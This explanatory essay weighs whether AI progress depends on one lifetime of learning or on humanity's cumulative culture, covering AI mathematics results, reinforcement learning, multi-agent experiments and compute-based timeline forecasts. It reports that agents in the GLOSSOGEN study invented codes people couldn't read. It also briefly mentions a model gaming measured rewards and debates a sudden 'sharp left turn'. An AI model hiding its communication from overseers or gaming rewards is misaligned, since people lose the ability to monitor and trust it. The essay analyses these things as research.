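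On 24 November, OpenAI published what it claims is a limit on how fast a computer can multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. For grids with n rows and n columns, the textbook method takes about n^3 steps. OpenAI says the best possible exponent is 2.25. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims it is 2. At least one of these claims must be wrong.

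The researchers Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed a second possible breakthrough in the same paper. One step of the proof implied a minimum size for any circuit that checks whether a list contains repeats. Computer scientists had sought a result of this kind since the early 1970s. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that OpenAI hadn't mentioned it, and Zamir wasn't sure that anyone there had noticed. Nobody has fully verified the result. If it holds up, the model will have found something important, though people had to recognise it.

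Even with many claims unverified, this record counts against the culture overhang hypothesis in mathematics. In October 2025, OpenAI's best-known success with Erdős problems was finding papers that other people had written. A year later, its models were solving problems that Bloom had picked for their difficulty. His list is a useful test because he picked the problems before the models solved them. A defender of the hypothesis could say that all of these were easy discoveries just beyond the frontier, and that the slowdown is still to come, but the hypothesis predicts nothing if a problem counts as easy whenever a model solves it.

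Gwern's explanation also needs some revision, because a model with fixed parameters can evidently discover something. Astra could keep notes while it worked on Epoch AI's problems, but nobody retrained it. Gwern's point about cost holds up better, since most of the money went to failed attempts, roughly as he expected of a search for new ideas.

### Outside mathematics

The evidence from other fields is more limited. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that its model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen told the *New York Times* that it had already studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. By the group's account, people did much of the work and the model started close to the answer. The case resembles Patel's medical example more than any theorem does, but it doesn't show that a model can make such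 a discovery from published records alone.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors judged the results and rejected both. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did about as well on one of the papers.

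Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges had already answered the same questions themselves, which may have made them harder to please. Still, the agents could write and run the code but did not produce research that experts accepted. Open-ended questions in AI research have no equivalent of Lean to check whether a model has succeeded.

### Learning from results

Pretraining teaches a model to predict what people wrote. To go beyond that, a model needs some other way to tell a better answer from a worse one.

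In games, the rules determine who wins, so a model can learn without human examples. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, first learned from records of human games. In 2017, AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. It played against itself, looking ahead from each position to find a better move than its first guess. It then trained on those moves and on who won, so it played better in the next round of games. It played about 44 million games of chess in nine hours, while a person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play fewer than 200,000. By the end, it was better than the strongest chess program of the time.

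AlphaZero rediscovered human chess knowledge, including many standard openings, without being taught it, and also found some things no player had known. It could do this because a computer can play a game quickly and can always determine who won.

Developers use a similar method when they train language models on problems with checkable answers. The model might try the same problem eight times, with a program scoring each attempt 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If two pass, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempts scored 0.75 above average and the failures 0.25 below. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make each successful attempt more likely and each failure less likely, in proportion to these differences.

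If all eight attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 57% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. If it succeeds one time in a thousand, the chance is 0.8%. Models therefore learn most from problems they can sometimes solve. An unsolved problem in mathematics usually isn't one of them, so a model has to work up to it through easier problems.

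Training can take a model beyond what people have recorded because the checker can verify an answer without having it in advance. Lean can confirm a proof of a theorem that nobody has proved before, just as a chess program can detect a checkmate that nobody has played before.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton made the general case for this approach in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that imitating people can make a machine competent at many things but can't take it past what people understand. A machine trained to imitate the thinking of five thousand years ago might have explained the world through spirits, and one trained to imitate the thinking of three hundred years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. To get from one explanation to the next, people had to make predictions, act in the world and see what happened. Silver and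 Sutton want AI systems to learn mainly this way, over months or years, from measurable results such as a patient's heart rate or a student's exam score.

DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written, then generated 100 million of its own. So 99.9% of the proofs it trained on were its own. But the human proofs may have mattered a lot, because a system that can't yet prove anything has no successes to learn from.

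Their case is strongest where a machine can try things quickly and safely. Checking a proof in Lean may take seconds, while a drug trial can take years, and nobody would let a model learn by trying a thousand bad drugs on patients. Measured results can also mislead, since a model rewarded for students' exam scores may learn to teach tricks for passing exams. In medicine too, a model can learn from experience things that people haven't recorded, but probably much more slowly than in mathematics.

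### Building on one another's work

People's discoveries last because other people keep and improve them. Some researchers are now trying to reproduce this process in groups of AI models. In these experiments, different models exchange solutions or messages, as people do, instead of combining parameters, which makes copies of one model identical.

Zhuang (2025), in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, built a system called POLIS from four small models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. A program produces mathematical problems that suit the group's current ability, and each model solves them alone. A solution is kept only if every other model marks it correct. The group then ranks the remaining solutions by qualities such as clarity and stores the best in a shared memory. After 1,024 solutions have passed, the models train on them.

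The models gained 8.8 to 18.9 percentage points on average across four tests of mathematics and science. They scored 2.9 to 6.5 points higher than with the best method for improving alone. Mixed groups also improved faster than groups of similar models, probably because different models make different mistakes.

Zhuang then removed one part of the system at a time. The full system averaged 54.8%. It averaged 45.5% without training on the stored solutions and 49.6% without the shared memory. Removing the peer checks caused the largest drop, to 37.8%. This was below the 41.5% that the four models had averaged at the start, because without the checks they were training on one another's mistakes.

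Some of the gains are small in absolute terms. Zhuang reports that the smallest model's score on a hard 30-problem competition improved by 63%, but that was a rise from 3.0% to 4.9%, or about half a problem. POLIS shows small models catching up with larger ones by building on one another's work, but because all of the tests had known answers, it doesn't show that they can add to what people know.

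*GLOSSOGEN* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) studies whether AI agents can develop a shared language and pass it on. In its game, only one agent can see and treat a sick alien, and only the other knows the treatments. Each character they send takes a second, so long messages can use up the time they need to save the alien.

The agents kept using English when they had a budget of 2,000 seconds, but when they had 150 seconds and could discuss between rounds what had gone wrong, they often invented a compact code that people couldn't read. The code had a kind of grammar, and agents could use it to say things they had never said before. Leading models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 consistently developed such codes, but weaker models didn't.

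The researchers then replaced one agent with a newcomer that could read the earlier messages and see what the agents had done, but couldn't see the discussions in which they had agreed what the code meant. Newcomers still learned the code, partly by asking questions. Even models that couldn't invent a code could learn an existing one, just as people can learn number words they couldn't have invented.

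Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that current models have the potential for cumulative culture. Passing on a code is an important part of that, but a group must also keep improving what it passes on. Finding a shorter way to describe an alien's symptoms also doesn't add to what is known about the world. If agents start storing real discoveries in codes like these, people will find them even harder to follow than OpenAI's proofs.

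### When copying makes things worse

When each model trains on text written by the previous one, the results tend to get worse, which researchers call model collapse. This happens partly because rare things disappear. Suppose a phrase appears once in every 10,000 sentences, and each generation writes 10,000 sentences by sampling at random from the previous generation's frequencies. The phrase has a 37% chance of being missing from the first generation's text, and once it is gone, no later generation can learn it. After ten generations, the chance that it has disappeared is 84%.

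In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained two models with 7 billion parameters through ten such generations, using 50,000 passages each time. They measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings also had similar structures. The score rose to 0.47 in the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. The early rise makes sense because regular patterns are easier to learn and copy. But without pressure to communicate, the models kept simplifying the text until it became less able to express different meanings.

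Throwing away the worst 30% of the passages in each generation prevented this decline, but throwing away a random 30% didn't. To find the worst passages, a larger model tested whether a reader could answer questions from each one, whether it contradicted itself and whether a summary kept its meaning.

This agrees with Zhuang's result and with Henrich's account of human culture, in which learners preserve a skill by copying the best example. It also suggests that text written by models isn't harmful in itself. AlphaProof could learn from 100 million of its own proofs because a program had rejected the bad ones. The judge in Guo and colleagues' experiment was less independent, since it had learned what good writing looks like from human text.

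## Should forecasts of AI count everyone's learning or one brain's?

A forecaster who measures AI progress in FLOP has to decide whether the target for matching people is one lifetime of learning or everyone's. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times the estimated 10^24 FLOP that one brain performs in a lifetime, but only one part in 200 million of the 10^35 FLOP that everyone who ever lived has performed. Developers passed the one-lifetime target years ago, but they are more than a decade away from the target based on everyone's learning.

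### Six estimates from biology

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI model, one that would raise the world economy's growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. She assumed that researchers would use the methods of 2020, improved by a few years of work at most. She made six estimates based on biology and gave each a weight.

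Cotra based one of her estimates on the lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP. She didn't expect a computer to learn as efficiently as a child, so she multiplied this figure by a central value of 1,000, with a long tail of higher values. She then reduced the probability of amounts of computation that companies could already afford, because somebody would presumably have trained such a model. This raised the central figure from 10^27 to about 10^28 FLOP. She gave the estimate a weight of only 5%.

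Cotra called her multiplier of 1,000 somewhat arbitrary, but it partly reflects how much experience models needed at the time. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, trained on as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years, or 100 lifetimes. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, practised for about 10,000 lifetimes. Cotra also used a rough comparison in which human inventions tended to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make as their natural counterparts. Babies may also be born with a feel for faces, objects and language that a model has to learn.

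Even with the multiplier, she doubted that so little computation would be enough. It might be if a model much smaller than a brain could do the job and learn from feedback that arrives within seconds, or if researchers found a way to train a brain-sized model on far less data than existing trends suggested it would need. She thought both unlikely. The estimate also implied a good chance that companies could already have trained a transformative model for between $30 million and $1 billion, but none had.

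Developers have since used that much computation. Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra used roughly 500 and 1,000 times the lifetime estimate, and the world economy isn't growing by 30% a year. New technology takes time to spread, so the lack of such growth is only weak evidence so far about the newest models. But GPT-4 used 21 times the lifetime estimate and has been available since 2023, which is fairly strong evidence that one lifetime of computation was not enough with the methods of the time.

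Cotra's largest estimate covers the computation of all animal nervous systems since the first neurons appeared, about 600 million years ago. That is roughly 10^16 seconds. She took nematodes, which are tiny worms, as typical of our ancestors over that period, and assumed that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP

Cotra's estimate based on evolution is a million times humanity's collective total. She gave it a weight of 10%, and left another 10% for the possibility that a transformative model would need more. She also thought developers could improve on evolution, for instance by using smaller populations and clearer tests of success.

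The other four estimates carried 75% of the weight. Three of them assume a neural network that runs on about ten times as much computation per second as a brain. They differ in the horizon, which is roughly how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. When a model predicts the next word, the horizon is about a second. Finding out which of two models is better at learning a new profession could take years. Longer horizons need more computation because the model has to run longer to learn each lesson. The fourth estimate also assumes long horizons, but with only about 750 million parameters, as many as the human genome has bytes.

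### Where culture enters the estimates

None of Cotra's six estimates counts what earlier people learned. When she presents them, she doesn't discuss cumulative culture, and she attributes people's ability to learn quickly to natural selection over hundreds of millions of generations. She has an estimate for one lifetime and another for all of animal evolution, but none for the roughly 300,000 years in which humans built up most of what they know.

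Cotra suggests training a population of AI agents together, letting them compete and cooperate in a rich simulated world for several years of simulated time. Training would favour the agents that did best. She hopes this would reproduce the pressure on early humans to out-think one another, when a slightly cleverer person could win more allies or deceive more enemies. OpenAI has tried a small version, in which teams of agents played hide-and-seek and developed strategies that nobody had taught them. But the purpose of Cotra's proposal is to produce a more intelligent agent, and it doesn't include a way for agents to store discoveries and pass them on.

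Human knowledge enters Cotra's forecast indirectly, through her reasons for thinking that horizons may be short. A model can imitate experts, or people can immediately reward it for choices they know will have good results later. She compares this to children who brush their teeth because adults approve, without having to discover tooth decay for themselves.

The compute requirement falls from 10^38 FLOP in her long-horizon estimate, where the central horizon is about a year, to 10^31 in her short-horizon estimate, where it is about half a minute. Inheriting knowledge is only one of several ways to shorten the horizon, so it can't explain the whole ten-million-fold reduction. But if it explains even a small part, a forecast that ignores it could be wrong by several years.

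### The case for one lifetime

In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Steven Byrnes argues that one lifetime of learning may be the right target if human intelligence comes from a learning method quite unlike today's neural networks. He assumes that people could understand this method, that nobody has found it yet and that somebody eventually will. He doesn't fully believe these assumptions, but sets out what would follow from them.

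If they are true, two of Cotra's objections fail. We can't infer how much data a different method would need from the amount that today's networks need. And companies couldn't have trained such a model earlier, however much money they had, because nobody knew how.

Byrnes also thinks the multiplier counts the same inefficiency twice. A brain runs on about 20 watts, while performing 10^15 FLOP/s on the hardware he considered would take about 200,000 watts. Carlsmith's conversion from neurons to FLOP already allows for doing the brain's work on chips. Multiplying by another 1,000 would imply that a machine needs 200 megawatts to do the work of one brain.

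This is a good objection to the part of the multiplier that came from comparing inventions with nature. It doesn't address Cotra's point about data, since efficient chips don't let a model learn from fewer examples. Byrnes's answer to that point relies entirely on the undiscovered learning method.

His own guess is that the multiplier should be well below 1. A laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it could simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. Likewise, if a circuit of 30 neurons produces a steady rhythm, a programmer could replace it with one line of code that generates a wave.

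Byrnes thinks it plausible (more than 25% likely) that within ten years of understanding the method, developers could use it on an industrial scale to train transformative AI. He thinks it also plausible that a training run would cost less than $10 million. AlphaStar's training took two weeks and about 10^23 FLOP, so the same computers could perform a lifetime's 10^24 FLOP in about 140 days.

These figures don't give a date, because nobody knows when researchers will find the method or whether it exists. They also depend on inherited knowledge, since Byrnes expects developers to teach the model with books, YouTube videos and virtual worlds. Without these, the model would be like a child who grew up alone, and 10^24 FLOP might leave it with very few useful skills.

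### Ranking brains and networks

Jacob Cannell also takes one lifetime as the target. In 2022 he multiplied each animal brain's computation per second by the time the animal takes to mature, and ranked the results alongside the training compute of well-known networks. The table gives some of his figures.

| Brain or network | Operations while learning |
|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10^11 |
| Honeybee | 10^17 |
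| AlexNet, which classifies images | 5 × 10^17 |
| Cat | 2 × 10^21 |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 |
| VPT, which plays Minecraft | 5 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Human | 10^25 |

Cannell argues that ranking brains and neural networks by computation broadly matches ranking them by intelligence, so the amount of computation explains most of the difference between an animal and a person, or between an older network and a newer one. He extended the trends in hardware and training compute to predict that AI would become about as capable as people between 2026 and 2032, and gave a 75% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2032.

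His figure for a person is ten times Carlsmith's central estimate, because he thinks today's networks would need about 10^16 FLOP/s to do what a brain does.

The ranking is suggestive, but it depends heavily on Cannell's judgement. No test compares a honeybee with an image classifier, and he had to decide for himself that VPT's intelligence lies somewhere between a cat's and a raven's. He also picked the examples, though he says he did so before calculating their places.

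Computation alone isn't enough for learning, as one case in his full list shows. Computers that mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum performed about 5 × 10^28 operations, 5,000 times his figure for a person, but learned nothing because they had no data and no task that required learning.

Cannell thinks humans differ from other animals mainly because their brains became large enough to pass on knowledge faster than death destroyed it. He doesn't add earlier generations' computation to his target, because their discoveries reach a learner through its data. He accepts that people depend on culture, as Claim 1 says, but not that a model needs everyone's computation.

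The next few years will test his forecast. Grok 4 used 50 times the computation he estimated for a person, and he expected that projects with several orders of magnitude more computation than a brain would probably have enough. If developers reach that level and their models still can't do what people can, something else must be missing, such as better methods or data.

### How many years the choice makes

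If training compute grows by the same factor every year, the time needed to reach a target is

years = log(target ÷ present amount) ÷ log(growth factor)

Training Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so humanity's collective total is 2 × 10^8 times larger. At Epoch AI's growth rate of fivefold a year, training compute would reach that total in about 12 years (log 2 × 10^8 ÷ log 5, or 8.3 ÷ 0.70). The table applies the same calculation to Cotra's central estimates.

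| Target | FLOP | Cotra's weight | Years after Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lifetime | 10^24 | none without the multiplier | already passed |
| One lifetime with the multiplier | 10^28 | 5% | 2 |
| Network with a short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 6 |
| Genome-sized model | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 10 |
| Network with a medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 11 |
| Everyone who has ever lived | 10^35 | not included | 12 |
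| Network with a long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 16 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 20 |

The collective total is close to the estimate Cotra gave the most weight, so a forecaster who counted everyone's learning would end up near the middle of her range, though for a different reason.

Because training compute is growing so quickly, even large uncertainty about the brain's speed changes the forecast by only a few years. Across Carlsmith's whole range of speeds, the collective total varies from about 10^33 to 10^37 FLOP, but the time until training compute reaches it varies only from 9 to 15 years. Better methods could also shorten the wait. If the computation needed for a given result halved every year while training compute grew fivefold, effective compute would grow tenfold a year and reach the collective total in about eight years.

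But training compute may not keep growing this fast. If the *New York Times* figure is right, GPT-6 Astra used only about twice as much compute as Grok 4, which came out more than a year earlier.

Money is a more serious limit. At Grok 4's cost of $490 million for 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 10^35 FLOP would cost about $100 quadrillion. If the computation a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost would fall by a factor of 64 in twelve years, to about $1.5 quadrillion. That is still more than ten times what the world economy produces in a year.

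Carl Shulman, a researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, told Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* that much of the recent growth came from moving a larger share of the world's resources into AI, which can happen only once. After that, growth depends on cheaper chips and a larger economy. Given this kind of limit, Shulman thought advanced AI was more likely to arrive in the next ten years than it would be if the probability were spread evenly over the century.

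Suppose compute keeps growing fivefold annually for five years after Grok 4, then grows by 46% a year because chips double in value for money every two years and the economy grows by 3% a year. Developers would then reach the collective total 34 years after Grok 4, around 2060, instead of after 12 years. In that case, it matters a great deal whether the right target is one lifetime or everyone's learning.

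None of these numbers supports a precise date. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky defends Cotra's method as a way to set limits on when transformative AI might arrive.

### Whether a model needs everyone's computation

GPT-4's training used about one five-billionth of the computation behind all human learning, yet its knowledge was already broader than any person's because it was trained on text recording what people had worked out. If acquiring human knowledge required as much computation as discovering it, GPT-4 would have learned almost nothing.

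Counting everyone's learning would still make sense if the important part of human ability were missing from the written record. Exams and mathematical proofs are among the things people have written down most fully, so a model's success at them may lead us to overestimate how much it can learn from the record. Where the record has gaps, as it does for much manual skill and for experiments nobody has done, a developer has to put some resources into discovery.

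But an AI has to learn only the knowledge that is missing. A robot that needs a billion hours of practice doesn't also have to reinvent metalworking and calculus. Each gap takes a different amount of learning to fill, and the 10^35 FLOP figure is of very little use for estimating that amount.

The combined computation of many brains is more useful for forecasting how much work AI could do after training. All the world's organised research uses at most 10^30 FLOP of brain computation a year, or about 3 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Matching that rate would take about 57 million chips as fast as those that trained Grok 4. If AI models could do research with the same computation as people, that many chips could match the whole research workforce. Shulman estimated in 2023 that factories were already making tens of millions of advanced chips a year.

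If a model needs a hundred times as much computation as a researcher to do the same work, replacing researchers would take a hundred times as many chips as it would if the model needed the same amount. Either way, everyone's computation belongs in the estimate of what it takes to run the models, not what it takes to train one. A single trained model can help with research without learning as much as all of humanity did, but replacing millions of researchers takes many copies of it.

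### Does civilization limit a clever machine?

Forecasts of how suddenly AI will improve also depend on how much of human intelligence comes from culture. In a 2017 essay, François Chollet, who later created the ARC-AGI puzzles, argued that human intelligence lies largely in civilization, including its language, books and tools, and that a brain that grows up without them can't do much. No single person has ever designed a mind better than their own, so Chollet saw no reason to expect that a single machine could set off an explosion of self-improvement. Civilization as a whole does improve itself, but each advance tends to make the next one harder.

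Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied the same year that brains must still matter a lot. Chimpanzees can live among people without learning to do science, so access to civilization alone can't explain why people can do it. A better mind might therefore get more out of the same civilization than people can.

Chollet's argument rules out a machine that becomes powerful by thinking alone, with no knowledge to start from and no way to experiment. It is weaker against a model that trained on humanity's records and uses human software and laboratories. Yudkowsky's comparison shows that a different brain can matter enormously, but it doesn't show how much a machine slightly better than a person would gain.

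A participant in a later online discussion scaled the timetable of evolution to the history of AI. *Homo erectus*, an early human species, appeared about 2 million years ago, out of the roughly 3.77 billion years since life began. The same fraction of AI's 65-year history is about twelve and a half days. The participant imagined Yudkowsky saying that AI could go from the level of *Homo erectus* to the level of modern humans in twelve days, or perhaps an hour. Yudkowsky called this a pretty good model of his view.

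The arithmetic assumes that AI research speeds up in the same way as evolution did. Whether that assumption holds depends on why humans took over the planet so quickly.

### Why human progress was so sudden

Some people who worry about advanced AI expect a "sharp left turn", a point when an AI system's abilities suddenly spread across many fields at once. They often point out that people went from stone tools to spacecraft in very little evolutionary time. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope argues that culture explains this rapid progress and that there is no reason to expect AI to repeat it.

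According to Pope, in most species almost everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, so only genetic changes can build up. Pope also calculates how much faster human culture works.

1. A brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a generation of twenty years.
2. If only one part in 10,000 of what it learns survives in the culture, that still equals more than 100,000 updates.
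3. Natural selection makes one update per generation, so culture advances about 100,000 times faster.

The result assumes that one change in a brain equals one generation of natural selection, and the figure of one part in 10,000 is also an assumption. But even if the true ratio were a thousand times smaller, culture would still be much faster than evolution.

Pope argues that developers don't throw away knowledge on this scale. They usually train a new model from scratch, but each one uses far more computation than the last. If every new model uses five times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used only a quarter as much as the newest. Reusing that work perfectly would bring a modest gain, far smaller than the gain culture brought to humans.

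A version of the essay titled *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* also describes two ways AI could still improve very quickly. AI systems could start doing most of the research that improves AI, or they could collect their own training data faster than scientists can. Pope expects either change to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture and to give researchers a chance to experiment along the way.

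Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, disputes the history. Animals already have other ways to pass on what they learn, including imitation. In two areas of the monkey brain, about 10% of the neurons respond both when a monkey does something and when it sees another do it. Kulveit asks why animals didn't evolve to pass on more knowledge much sooner, if doing so was so valuable and their brains were already equipped for it.

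He suggests that culture may have started a second process of evolution, in which ideas competed and spread between brains, and that this process led to fire, language and trade. To show how sudden such a start could be, he imagines a world where repeating one exact sequence of 128 bits works as a magic spell. In that world, our ancestors might have been able to remember and teach the sequence long before anyone stumbled on it.

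Pope replied that animals' other channels for passing on information are full. Young animals learn about as much from their parents as the parents learned from theirs, so each generation gets the same benefit and knowledge doesn't build up. This fits what Shulman told Patel about other primates. They sometimes copy a useful trick but don't teach it reliably, so they have made no technological progress for hundreds of thousands of years. Pope's reply still doesn't explain what first allowed humans to keep more knowledge from one generation to the next.

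Pope's argument works only if the cause of the human jump is known and absent from AI. Kulveit's objection makes the first condition doubtful. There is some reason to doubt the second too, because copies of a chatbot usually don't learn from one another's conversations, which Kulveit gives as an example of how inefficient AI learning still is. If developers found a reliable way to keep and pool useful lessons from billions of conversations, models might improve quickly.

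The gain would probably be much smaller than the one humans got from culture, because models already learn from humanity's records in training and most conversations contain little that is new to them. But nobody has measured how much useful knowledge copies lose in this way, so Pope can't rule out a jump by pointing only to the computation used in training.

### Brains are small and lives are short

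Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented on a simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues in which larger brains and learning from others reinforce each other under the right conditions, which can lead to cumulative culture. Shah observed that the simulated species needs to learn from others because brains are hard to enlarge and individuals die. AI doesn't face these limits in the same way, because the cost of a model grows roughly in line with its size and a model doesn't have to age.

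In his conversation with Patel, Shulman gives the example of a small animal whose young die at a rate of half every three months. Only about one in a thousand would survive for thirty months, so a long childhood would be a terrible strategy, however much the survivors learned. A developer who trains a model for ten times as long pays roughly ten times as much, but faces no comparable risk of losing the model partway through.

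Shulman concludes that animals get far less training than would be ideal for brains of their size. Under the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 10^14 parameters, as many as a brain has synapses, would train on about 2 × 10^15 tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 12 million years to read that many. The rule comes from much smaller models and may not hold at that size.

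Shah's point weakens the case for counting everyone's learning. Humanity needed billions of learners partly because each one forgot, aged and died, and every replacement had to learn the basics again. A machine that kept its knowledge could avoid most of that repetition. It would still have to run new experiments and go through failed attempts, since it couldn't know in advance which ideas would work, however long it lasted.

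Shah expects that, in practice, AI models will need to learn from others to use the knowledge people have already built up.

The table shows what each position implies. Calendar years for the computation targets start from Grok 4's release in 2025.

| Position | What matters most | Implication for timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, lifetime estimate | One lifetime with the multiplier, about 10^28 FLOP | Enough computation by about 2027, though she gave this a weight of only 5% |
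| Cotra, three network estimates | 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, depending on the horizon | About 2031 to 2041 at fivefold growth, sooner with better methods |
| Cotra, evolution estimate | 10^41 FLOP | About 2046 at fivefold growth, much later if growth slows |
| Byrnes | One lifetime or less, with an undiscovered learning method | Plausibly within ten years of understanding the method, with no date for that |
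| Cannell | One lifetime, about 10^25 FLOP | 75% chance of general AI by 2032 |
| Counting everyone's learning | 10^35 FLOP | About 2037 at fivefold growth, or about 2060 if growth slows after five years |
| Chollet | Progress of civilization as a whole | Gradual improvement, with no sudden jump from one clever machine |
| Yudkowsky | Quality of the individual mind | No date, but possibly only days between early-human and modern-human ability |
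| Pope | Lack of an unused advantage like the one culture gave humans | No date, with any rapid improvement less abrupt than the human one |
| Kulveit | Uncertainty about what caused the human jump | No date, and a sudden jump remains possible |
| Shah | Freedom from small brains and short lives | No date, but no need to repeat humanity's many separate lifetimes of learning |
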